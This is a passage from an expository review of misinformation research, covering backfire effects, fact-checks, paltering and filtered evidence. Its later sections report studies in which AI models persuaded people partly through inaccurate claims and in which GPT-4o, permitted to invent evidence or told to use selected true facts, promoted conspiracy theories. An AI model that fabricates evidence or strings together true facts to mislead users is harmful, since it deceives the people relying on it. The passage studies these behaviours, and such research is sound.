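About 300 people will have answered 3 the first time, and about 100 of them will now answer 5. To the researcher, those 100 people's belief will appear to have risen by two points, although the correction worked on all of them. Without any correction, about 300 of the 900 people would have given a higher answer the second time.

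Everyone for whom the correction seemed to backfire had started with a low answer. This is regression to the mean, in which someone who happens to give an unusually low answer will probably give a higher one next time. Researchers can remove much of this noise by asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers, and can measure what remains by including a group that receives no correction.

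Nyhan and Reifler asked participants about their belief only once, after the article, and compared separate groups, so regression to the mean cannot explain their result. But their groups were very small, and unreliable answers make small groups more likely to differ by chance.

Published results fit this suspicion. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfire in 37% of the measures that used one question and 8% of those that used several. The two kinds of study may have differed in other ways, so the researchers then tested the idea directly.

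Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked 388 Americans in one experiment and 532 others in a second to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. About half of the participants received a short correction after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief rose by at least two points in 12.7% of cases with a correction and in 24.0% of cases without one. The second experiment produced the same pattern. No claim in either experiment showed such a rise significantly more often with a correction than without one. Corrections seemed to backfire more often on less reliable questions, and reliability accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire rates between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

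These results show that some people's ratings rise without any correction, which may explain some of the 17% of DebunkBot users who reported more certainty in their theory afterward. However, ratings should vary less over a few minutes than over three weeks, so some of those users may really have become more certain.

The 2022 experiments also tested two of the proposed causes. Corrections did not backfire more often when people considered the claim important, to themselves or to society, or when they had believed it strongly beforehand. In the second experiment, belief rose more for claims that people had believed weakly. These findings count against the idea that people respond to a threat to their identity by believing more strongly, at least among ordinary survey participants, since the researchers did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists.

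The familiarity explanation had slightly more support. Corrections seemed to backfire more often when few people had heard the claim before, as the theory predicts. But people also answer questions about unfamiliar claims less consistently, and once the researchers controlled for this, novelty explained little or nothing more.

Direct tests have also mostly failed to show that corrections backfire by making false claims more familiar. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a repeat of an earlier vaccine experiment that had found backfire. The new version used several questions for each outcome and waited a week before the final test, and it did not find the effect. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small familiarity effect in its first experiment, but across the series, people who saw corrections of false claims that were new to them generally did not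 believe those claims more than people who had never heard them. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) cited in a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the false claim and corrections that did not. A chatbot can therefore name the myth it is rejecting.

### How far fact-checks move beliefs, and for how long

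Corrections written by people usually work, though less well than the writers might hope. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, these reduced belief in the false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's length, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The reductions in the first experiments with debunking dialogues were similar, at 12 to 17 points out of 100, but the results are not directly comparable because the dialogues involved people who already believed a conspiracy theory.

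Political claims seem harder to correct. Nathan Walter and colleagues pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks in *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (2020) and found a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from one another. People's existing beliefs and ideology weakened the effect further.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a much larger fall in belief in 2022. Three weeks after the corrections, average belief was nearly 1.2 standard deviations below the first ratings of people who had received no corrections. Part of the difference arises because they averaged each person's ratings over 21 claims. Such averages vary less between people than single ratings do, so the same fall in belief amounts to more standard deviations. Some of the claims were also trivia that nobody had a reason to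 defend, such as one about Marmite.

Nyhan has since argued against the popular reading of his own work. In "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2021), he argues that corrections usually make beliefs more accurate, but that the gains often fade, or disappear when politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim. On this view, a person who hears one accurate answer and then a month of contrary messages may well return to the old belief even if the answer did not backfire.

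### The narrower claims that survive

The general claim that correcting committed people tends to make them more wrong has not held up in these tests. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* advises people who write corrections not to hold back for fear of backfire, which it says happens "only occasionally". Some narrower claims remain unresolved.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested how people respond to a correction when they haven't first seen the false claim. Such corrections did not generally backfire. However, participants who had reason to doubt the correction relied more on the false claim in their written answers, though not on rating scales. Because the effect appeared on only one type of measure, it needs to be replicated before anyone bases advice on it. It is still relevant to chatbots because many users distrust the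 companies that make them.

Advance warnings can also have unwanted effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that teach viewers to spot manipulative techniques. Some viewers became worse at recognising harmless content, less confident in their own judgement, or more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were small and varied with context. They are not backfire in the strict sense, because the videos did not correct any particular claim.

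The most troubling evidence that corrections backfire concerns what people intend to do. In a 2014 study, Nyhan and colleagues corrected false beliefs about vaccines, and people who already disliked vaccination became less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result in 2015 among people worried about side effects. A later researcher repeated the 2015 study with the same methods and questions and found no backfire. The effect is therefore uncertain, but a study would have to measure intentions, not just beliefs, to detect it.

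## The view that people accept the fact and keep the attitude

In several well-known experiments on politics, people gave up a false belief when shown the figures but kept their opinion of the politician who had spread it. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this, since it is easier to justify liking a politician than to defend a number that anyone can look up. If this pattern is general, experiments that measure only belief overstate the effect of an accurate answer.

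### Fact-checks that left support where it was

In *Processing political misinformation*, Briony Swire and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements that Donald Trump made in 2015 while seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10, read two or three sentences explaining why it was true or false, and rated it again, some at once and others a week later. In the first round of ratings, Republicans gave the false statements about 6 out of 10 when they knew the statements were Trump's and about 4.5 when they did not, according to PsyPost.

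The explanations lowered belief in the false statements among Trump's supporters as well as his opponents, though some of that belief had returned a week later. His supporters' feelings towards him and their intention to vote for him hardly changed. In a second experiment, in July 2016, his supporters learned that three of his statements were false and three were true, and then rated their likelihood of voting for him 0.21 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The supporters whose belief in the false statements fell most were not noticeably more likely to reduce their support for him.

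In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks under conditions that should have made people resist them. They ran their first experiment weeks before the 2016 election, with one sample from Morning Consult, a polling company, and another from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a news report on Trump's convention speech, in which he described a country suffering from rising crime. Some versions added FBI figures showing a long fall in violent crime, and some of those also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures and suggesting that nobody should trust the FBI.

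The figures changed beliefs anyway. Participants rated how crime had changed over the previous ten years on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more crime. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. When Manafort both rejected the figures and attacked the FBI, they averaged 3.65, so his response may have undone about two-fifths of the fact-check's effect.

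The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, in which Trump said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of the participants then read a fact-check saying that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Trump supporters' beliefs moved closer to the official figures. Five days later, those who had read the fact-check were somewhat less likely to say that he had won the debate, but no less likely to plan to vote for him.

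Economists ran a similar test in France a month before the 2017 presidential election (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2018, *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*). They divided 2,480 voters from five regions where the far right was strong into four groups. One group read only claims by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, including her remark that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, who must therefore have come for money. Another read only official figures, which put men at 58% of the migrants who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015. A third group read both, and the fourth read nothing.

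Most voters who saw the official figures learned them, even if they had also read Le Pen's claims. But reading her claims raised the share of people who intended to vote for her by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they also saw the figures.

| Experiment | People | Belief after the fact-check | Support after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Processing political misinformation*, second experiment | Trump supporters | Lower for his false statements | Likelihood of voting for him down 0.21 out of 10 |
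| Nyhan and colleagues, crime, Morning Consult | Trump supporters | Down 0.86 on a five-point scale | Favourability down 0.10 on a five-point scale |
| Nyhan and colleagues, crime, Mechanical Turk | Trump supporters | Down 0.97 | Favourability down 0.21 |
| Nyhan and colleagues, jobs | Trump supporters | Down 0.54 on a five-point scale | No detectable change in vote |
| Barrera and colleagues | French voters | Closer to the official figures | No difference in intention to vote for Le Pen |

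The first row compares the same people before and after. The others compare people who read the fact-check with people who read only the politician's claim. Neither change in favourability was statistically significant, but that does not show that favourability stayed the same. The Mechanical Turk estimate is compatible with both no change and a fall of nearly half a point.

Barrera and colleagues argue that the fact-check failed to reduce Le Pen's support because it kept people thinking about immigration, one of her main issues. Voters who had read nothing were more likely to support her if they thought the refugee situation was worse than it was, so correcting that belief should have reduced her support. Yet voters who read only the official figures supported her slightly more than those who read nothing, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers first called this attention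 to immigration the main explanation, but in the version published in 2020 they said only that it could explain at least part of the effect.

This explanation does not require motivated reasoning. The effects were particularly large among people who had not voted for Le Pen in 2012 and who overestimated unemployment among immigrants. These people had no loyalty to her to protect. The fact-check also weakened one effect of her claims. Compared with people who read nothing, the share who thought that refugees came for economic reasons was 13 points higher among those who read only Le Pen's claims, but only 7 points higher among those who also read the official figures.

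### How many false statements it takes

One false statement is weak evidence about a politician, especially one whose supporters already know that he exaggerates. Swire's participants also learned that Trump had been right as often as he was wrong. In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) therefore varied the ratio of true to false statements. They showed 370 Australians statements by either the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, or the opposition leader, Bill Shorten. Support for the politician did not change when four of his statements were false and four were true.

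When four statements were false and only one was true, support fell, even among people who leaned towards the politician's side. Average feelings towards him dropped from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who lost more belief in the false statements also tended to withdraw more support. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the drop in support lasted.

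An unpublished American experiment with the same design, using statements by Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, found a much smaller drop, from 0.45 to 0.43. Aird and colleagues suggest this is because American politics is more polarised, and because Americans already rated the other side's politician so low that the ratings had little room to fall. The Australian result still shows that attitudes can respond to facts when enough of them support the same conclusion. Some of the resistance in the earlier experiments was probably a reasonable response to limited evidence.

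### How people agree on a fact and disagree about its meaning

Brian Gaines and colleagues studied American opinion on the Iraq war in 2007. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the study found that Democrats and Republicans both updated their beliefs about the war fairly accurately as it went on, but interpreted the same facts differently. Interpretation here includes judging whether a number is high or low, explaining what caused it, and deciding what it implies about the people in charge. Two people can agree on how many soldiers have died, yet one can call the number a disaster while the other calls it low for a war, and no official figure can settle that disagreement.

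The political scientist Martin Bisgaard ran four randomised experiments in several countries on how people assign credit and blame (*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan‐Motivated Reasoning*, 2019). He found that people with strong party loyalties may accept the same facts as their opponents and still defend their side by choosing whom to credit or blame. Accepting the facts can prompt this defence, because government supporters need to excuse the government only if they admit that the economy is shrinking.

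A made-up case shows how this can work. A woman who votes for the governing party thinks there is a 30% chance that the economy is shrinking. She also thinks that if it is, government policy is 60% responsible. A crude measure of how much the economy counts against the government in her mind is one number multiplied by the other:

0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

She asks a chatbot, which gives her official figures showing that output has fallen for six months. She accepts them and raises her 30% to 90%. If her view of who is responsible stayed the same, the economy would now count three times as heavily against the government:

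0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

But she has also read that other countries are struggling and that energy prices have risen. She decides that government policy is only 20% responsible:

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Her belief about the economy has become accurate, and the government has lost nothing in her eyes.

A worldwide slump is a good reason to blame a government less, so her reasoning is not necessarily biased. It would look biased if she gave the same government 60% of the credit once growth returned. A supporter of the opposition would look just as biased if he raised the government's share of the blame to 90% after reading the same figures and then gave it no credit for the recovery.

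Researchers have often found this kind of double standard, in which government supporters credit the government for good results and blame outside forces, such as the global economy, for bad ones. Mathias Wessel Tromborg, a political scientist at Aarhus University, draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that voters need to understand how responsibility is divided among the options on the ballot to hold politicians accountable, and that comparing the government with outside forces is not enough to show whether voters understand this.

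Researchers also don't always find blame-shifting. Nyhan and colleagues asked participants in their crime experiment to choose an explanation for the trend. Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen did not particularly favour explanations that suited conservatives, such as tougher policing and longer prison sentences. Instead they thought less of the source. In the Morning Consult sample, they rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 3.0 on a four-point scale without the fact-check and 2.7 with it, even though those statistics had just changed their beliefs. Nyhan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Khanna and Sood (2018) in which people paid for correct answers gave more of them but thought the study less fair.

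### Chatbots that argue about the policy itself

The fact-checks in these experiments only corrected one claim, but a chatbot can also discuss who deserves the blame or argue directly for a policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. People then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

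The AI models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

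| Who argued for the policy | Shift in attitude compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that people accept facts and keep their attitudes.

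The difference from the fact-checking experiments has several likely causes. The AI argued directly for the policy, so people did not have to work out what the facts implied. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a fact-check of Trump contained one or two, and Aird's experiment suggests that the number matters. The debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and many people probably care less about those issues than about their party's candidate for president.

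AI can also change people's views of candidates, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI shifted voters' preferences, and evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. Those conversations are closer to what happens when someone simply asks a question. AI can change attitudes towards groups too. The Claude dialogues about antisemitic conspiracy theories made some participants view Jews more favourably.

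The changes in policy attitudes mostly faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An experiment that ended right after the conversation would have seriously overstated how much people's politics had changed.

AI also influenced donations in a separate experiment, where participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either conversation.

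### Persuasion does not depend on accuracy

The truth of what the AI wrote may not be why it changed attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, and counted the checkable claims in each. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and some of the models made far more errors than others.

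Participants were also poor at judging the accuracy of what they read. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Thirteen groups is a small sample, and counting claims after the fact cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But the researchers also tested volume experimentally, by making one version of the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before replying. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect shrank by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

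This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which an AI told to be brief reduced belief in conspiracy theories at least as much as a wordier one. But the brief AI still wrote 588 words per conversation, while the restricted AI in the policy experiment wrote roughly 350 and had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply. The subject may also matter, because an AI that knows only that a person dislikes a policy, and not why, may have to try many arguments before it finds one that works.

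Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims made an answer more persuasive. Each claim may have added a little, more claims may have made it more likely that one would suit the listener, or people may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a long and accurate answer could persuade people who had hardly considered its content. Because users rarely notice errors, the researchers conclude that accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

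### Better answers without better judgement

An accurate chatbot can correct someone's belief without helping them judge the next claim on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each one with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. Then they judged new headlines without help. The researchers had already discarded the items that the AI got wrong in testing, so its verdicts on the rest should have been reliable.

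With the AI's help, participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than before the conversation. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new headlines they judged alone at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the fourth week. Almost all of that decline came from failing to recognise fakes. Their accuracy at the start of sessions, before they talked to the AI, did not improve either. It was 6.8 points lower by the fourth week, a difference that could be due to chance.

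The experiment gives good reason to doubt that such conversations teach people to spot fake news, but it does not show that they make people worse at it. It had no group that judged headlines for a month without AI, so it cannot rule out that participants grew bored or careless as the sessions went on. Each person judged only a handful of headlines at a time, and 38 of the 105 people who began the study dropped out or failed attention checks.

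The way the AI talked to people may have affected how well they spotted fakes. When it asked guiding questions, participants tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. They tended to do worse afterwards if it had asked how confident they were. But Rani and colleagues tested 21 such features, and a few would probably look important by chance. Eighteen participants started out sceptical of the AI and came to trust it over the four weeks. By the end, one of them said it had taught them to identify true information by checking several credible sources.

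## The view that true facts become ammunition for false conclusions

A person can believe an accurate answer and still use it to mislead others. For example, a campaigner against a vaccine might post that it can inflame the heart but leave out how rarely it does. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the post. If this is common, much of the harm comes from the false conclusions other people draw.

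### Paltering, lying and honest emphasis

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". Its example is a business owner whose sales have grown for ten years but who expects no growth next year. A negotiating partner wants to know about next year, and the owner can mislead them in three ways.

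| What the owner does | Truth of the words | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "I expect sales to grow next year" | False | Lie by commission |
| Answers that sales have grown consistently for ten years | True | Palter |
| Stays silent when the partner assumes that sales will grow | No claim made | Lie by omission |

Paltering, or using true statements to mislead, can create a false belief even in reply to a direct question, whereas a lie by omission works only if the other person already holds the false belief or never asks.

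Every short statement leaves something out, so a test for deception must also include whether the speaker knows what the listener will conclude. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist at Harvard, explains that a palterer "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". A doctor who tells a man of 20 about the risk to men of his age, and skips the figures for older women, is being selective but honest because the missing figures would not change the man's decision, whereas the campaigner leaves out the one fact that would change his readers' minds.

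If the campaigner sincerely thinks the vaccines are worse for everyone's heart, he is mistaken rather than paltering, but he misleads his readers just as much. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that such sincere cases are common, because people recall the evidence that suits them without noticing what they have left out. Readers usually can't tell from a post alone whether its writer is mistaken or paltering.

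People are more willing to palter, which means to mislead with true statements, than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Participants who told the truth had a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus. One group could instead lie by saying the car had never had problems, which gave them an 80% chance. The other group could instead palter by saying the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble last week in extreme cold, which gave them a 60% chance. Although paltering was less likely to earn the bonus than lying, 71% of the second group chose to palter, while 55% of the first group chose to lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the lie.

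In a survey by the same team, 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright. These two figures call for some caution because Harvard concluded that one of the team, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where Gino's co-authors account for the data in this paper, three of the four say she helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know. Rogers has since posted the survey data for others to check.

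In later experiments, palterers thought their conduct more ethical than their targets did. Once the target found out, paltering damaged a negotiator's reputation about as much as lying. Participants judged paltering most harshly when it answered a direct question. But these experiments all involved negotiations between two people in which the target could later discover the truth, whereas someone who reads a misleading post from a stranger may never learn what it left out.

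### Three positive studies out of ten

A small calculation shows how far true statements can mislead a reader. Suppose researchers have run ten studies of whether a food supplement improves memory. Each study finds an effect with probability 0.7 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it does not. Three studies find an effect and seven find none. At the start, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplement works, or odds of 1 to 1.

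Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A positive study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a negative one by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7.

A reader who sees all ten studies multiplies by 7/3 three times and by 3/7 seven times. Three of each cancel out:

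(7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷ = (3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.034

Odds of 0.034 to 1 are a probability of 0.034/1.034, or about 3%. The supplement almost certainly does not work.

Now someone who sells the supplement quotes the three positive studies, accurately, and the reader takes them for the whole record:

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

The probability is 12.7/13.7, or about 93%. True statements alone have moved the reader from undecided to nearly sure of a claim that the full record all but rules out.

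A third reader is more suspicious. She knows that ten studies exist, and that the seller would have shown her three positive ones whenever there were at least three to show. All she has learned, then, is that at least three of the ten found an effect. To find out how much that is worth, she first works out the chance of getting fewer than three, by adding the chances of none, one and two:

- If the supplement works: 0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.002
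- If it does not: 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.383

The chance of at least three is therefore about 0.998 if the supplement works and 0.617 if it does not. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

0.998 / 0.617 ≈ 1.62

The probability is 1.62/2.62, or about 62%. Being suspicious has corrected most of her error, but her estimate is still far above 3%. Knowing that the seller is selective doesn't tell her how the other seven studies came out, and she needs the rest of the record to find out.

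Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality, illustrated this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a salesman who must tell the truth but can leave out some of what he knows. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues against ignoring such a person altogether, because it is hard to make a convincing case for many false claims. The supplement example supports this. If the seller could show seven positive studies, the suspicious reader should move to about 98%, since a useless supplement would produce seven or more only about once in a hundred times.

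The answer also depends on what the seller would have done with different results. If she knew that he always showed every positive study he had, she would infer from seeing only three that the other seven had failed, and she would be back at 3%. Readers of a social media post rarely know the poster's habits or the number of studies.

### Accurate stories that put people off vaccination

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how misleading but largely accurate stories affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a story does widespread harm only if it both persuades people and reaches many of them, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

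The researchers measured persuasion in randomised experiments, showing thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asking whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that headlines suggesting harm lowered intentions whether or not they were true. The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

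Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced the intention to vaccinate more per view, but few people saw them. They drew 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged stories lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

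One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. Its headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that the CDC was investigating the cause. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media read only the headline.

The figure of 46 compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, some of which may be false because fact-checkers do not examine everything. Websites with a poor record for accuracy drew 5.1% of the views, far more than the flagged stories did. *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (Allen, 2024) nevertheless describes the result as a roughly 50-fold difference between factually accurate and outright false content. The broad conclusion probably holds because the mainstream stories had such a large audience, but the exact ratio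 for true stories is unknown.

The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, points out that Facebook also affected the ratio by limiting the spread of stories that fact-checkers had flagged. False stories might do relatively more harm on a platform without such limits. The estimate also relies on what people in a survey said they intended to do after reading a headline. An exploratory analysis suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have taken the vaccine if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories, but that figure also assumes that people acted on their intentions.

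The study shows that very large numbers of readers draw false conclusions from accurate reports, but not that anyone was paltering. The *Tribune*'s editors may just have wanted an eye-catching headline, and the story probably worried many of the people who shared it.

### Real news in the hands of people who share fake news

Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, examined which articles from mainstream outlets were popular with people who also shared fake news, meaning articles from websites that regularly publish false content. They looked at news articles shared between May 2018 and November 2021 by a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users who had been matched to voter records.

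The researchers scored pairs of one fake and one real article by how many people had shared both, adjusting for each article's popularity. Mainstream articles scoring in the top 1% counted as "co-shared". The comparison group was articles from the same outlets that scored outside the top 5%.

A program then reduced each article to simple statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles", which Goel and colleagues call narratives. They collected more than 27,000 narratives from fake news articles and from claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted how often the same narratives appeared in mainstream articles. Co-shared articles contained 0.94 of them on average, and the comparison articles contained 0.58.

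All news about vaccines uses similar phrases, so some overlap is unavoidable, and the researchers treat the 0.58 as background noise. Conservative audiences might also explain part of the gap. After the researchers allowed for the politics of each article's audience, the odds that a co-shared article contained such a narrative were still modestly higher, at 1.24 times those of a comparison article.

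Goel and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but someone could easily read it as proof that the vaccines had failed. Vaccinated people can make up most of the deaths even when a vaccine works well, if most people are vaccinated. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 900,000 are vaccinated and 10 in every 100,000 of them die of covid, which makes 90 deaths. The other 100,000 people are unvaccinated and die at five times that rate, which makes 50 deaths. Vaccinated people then account for 64% of the deaths, even though the vaccine has cut the risk of dying by 80%. The newspaper later changed the headline.

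Other articles became misleading only when people shared them in a new context. In August 2020, as claims about fraud with postal votes were spreading, the *Post* ran a history article headlined "Mail-in ballots were part of a plot to deny Lincoln reelection in 1864". People who had shared fake news about voter fraud shared it more than any other of the paper's 99 articles about postal voting or voter fraud in the dataset. Users also recirculated a 2012 *New York Times* report on faulty postal ballots, and one stressed that "Even The NY Times agreed".

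Individual cases served the same purpose. When a postal worker in West Virginia pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, a user with a history of sharing fake news about voter fraud posted the report to mock the idea that such fraud never happens. The case shows that fraud occurs, which election officials do not deny, but it is very weak evidence that fraud decided a presidential election.

Someone with a doubtful case has reasons to cite a reputable source. Goel and colleagues suggest that people avoid sharing fake news partly because it makes them look bad, and that a mainstream article lets them make the same point with less damage to their reputation. The car sellers in Rogers's experiment had a similar reason to prefer paltering, since a true statement let them mislead a buyer and still think fairly well of themselves. Mainstream articles are also shared more widely. In Goel and colleagues'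 data, the average co-shared mainstream article had about 121 sharers, compared with about 58 for the average fake one.

Goel and colleagues conclude that users "strategically repurpose" mainstream news, but their main analysis covers only the articles, not what people wrote when sharing them. A person who believes that vaccines are dangerous will share both fake and real stories on that theme without any strategy. The researchers did rule out one other explanation, that people were sharing the articles to criticise them. Three readers examined 100 tweets by users with a record of sharing fake news, and at least two of the three saw criticism of the article or its source in only 3 tweets.

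The examples also suggest that misuse doesn't explain all of the co-sharing. Goel and colleagues examined nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets that contained a narrative about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had sensational headlines, and two were old stories about failures of other vaccines. The other four had no obvious use for misleading anyone.

### An AI limited to accurate claims

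A person who wants to mislead others with newspaper stories has to find a suitable one, but an AI can assemble suggestive facts on request. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested how persuasive such a selection can be in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The researchers chose undecided people so that they could compare persuasion in both directions. An AI fact-checker later rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

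The second and third experiments used OpenAI's standard GPT-4o. In the second, it had permission to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers instructed it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI fact-checker also rated the claims GPT-4o made for its assigned side.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
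|---|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Accurate claims only | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Telling the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but barely affected its ability to debunk them. In the first experiment, the researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It persuaded people in both directions about as well as the standard model did when free to invent evidence.

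In 14.8% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt, which explains part of the drop. Often it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect. This is a better estimate of what selected facts can do than the overall figure of 4.6 points, which also includes people whom the AI talked out of the theory.

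Costello and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing an argument's local truth, which is whether each of its claims is true, from its global truth, which is whether its conclusion is true. Consider the theory that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. An AI could point out that aircraft sometimes leave white trails that last for hours, that several American states pay for cloud seeding to produce rain, and that the US Navy secretly released bacteria near San Francisco in 1950. All three claims are true, but the trails form when water vapour freezes, and the other two claims concern different activities. A listener may still feel that together they support the theory.

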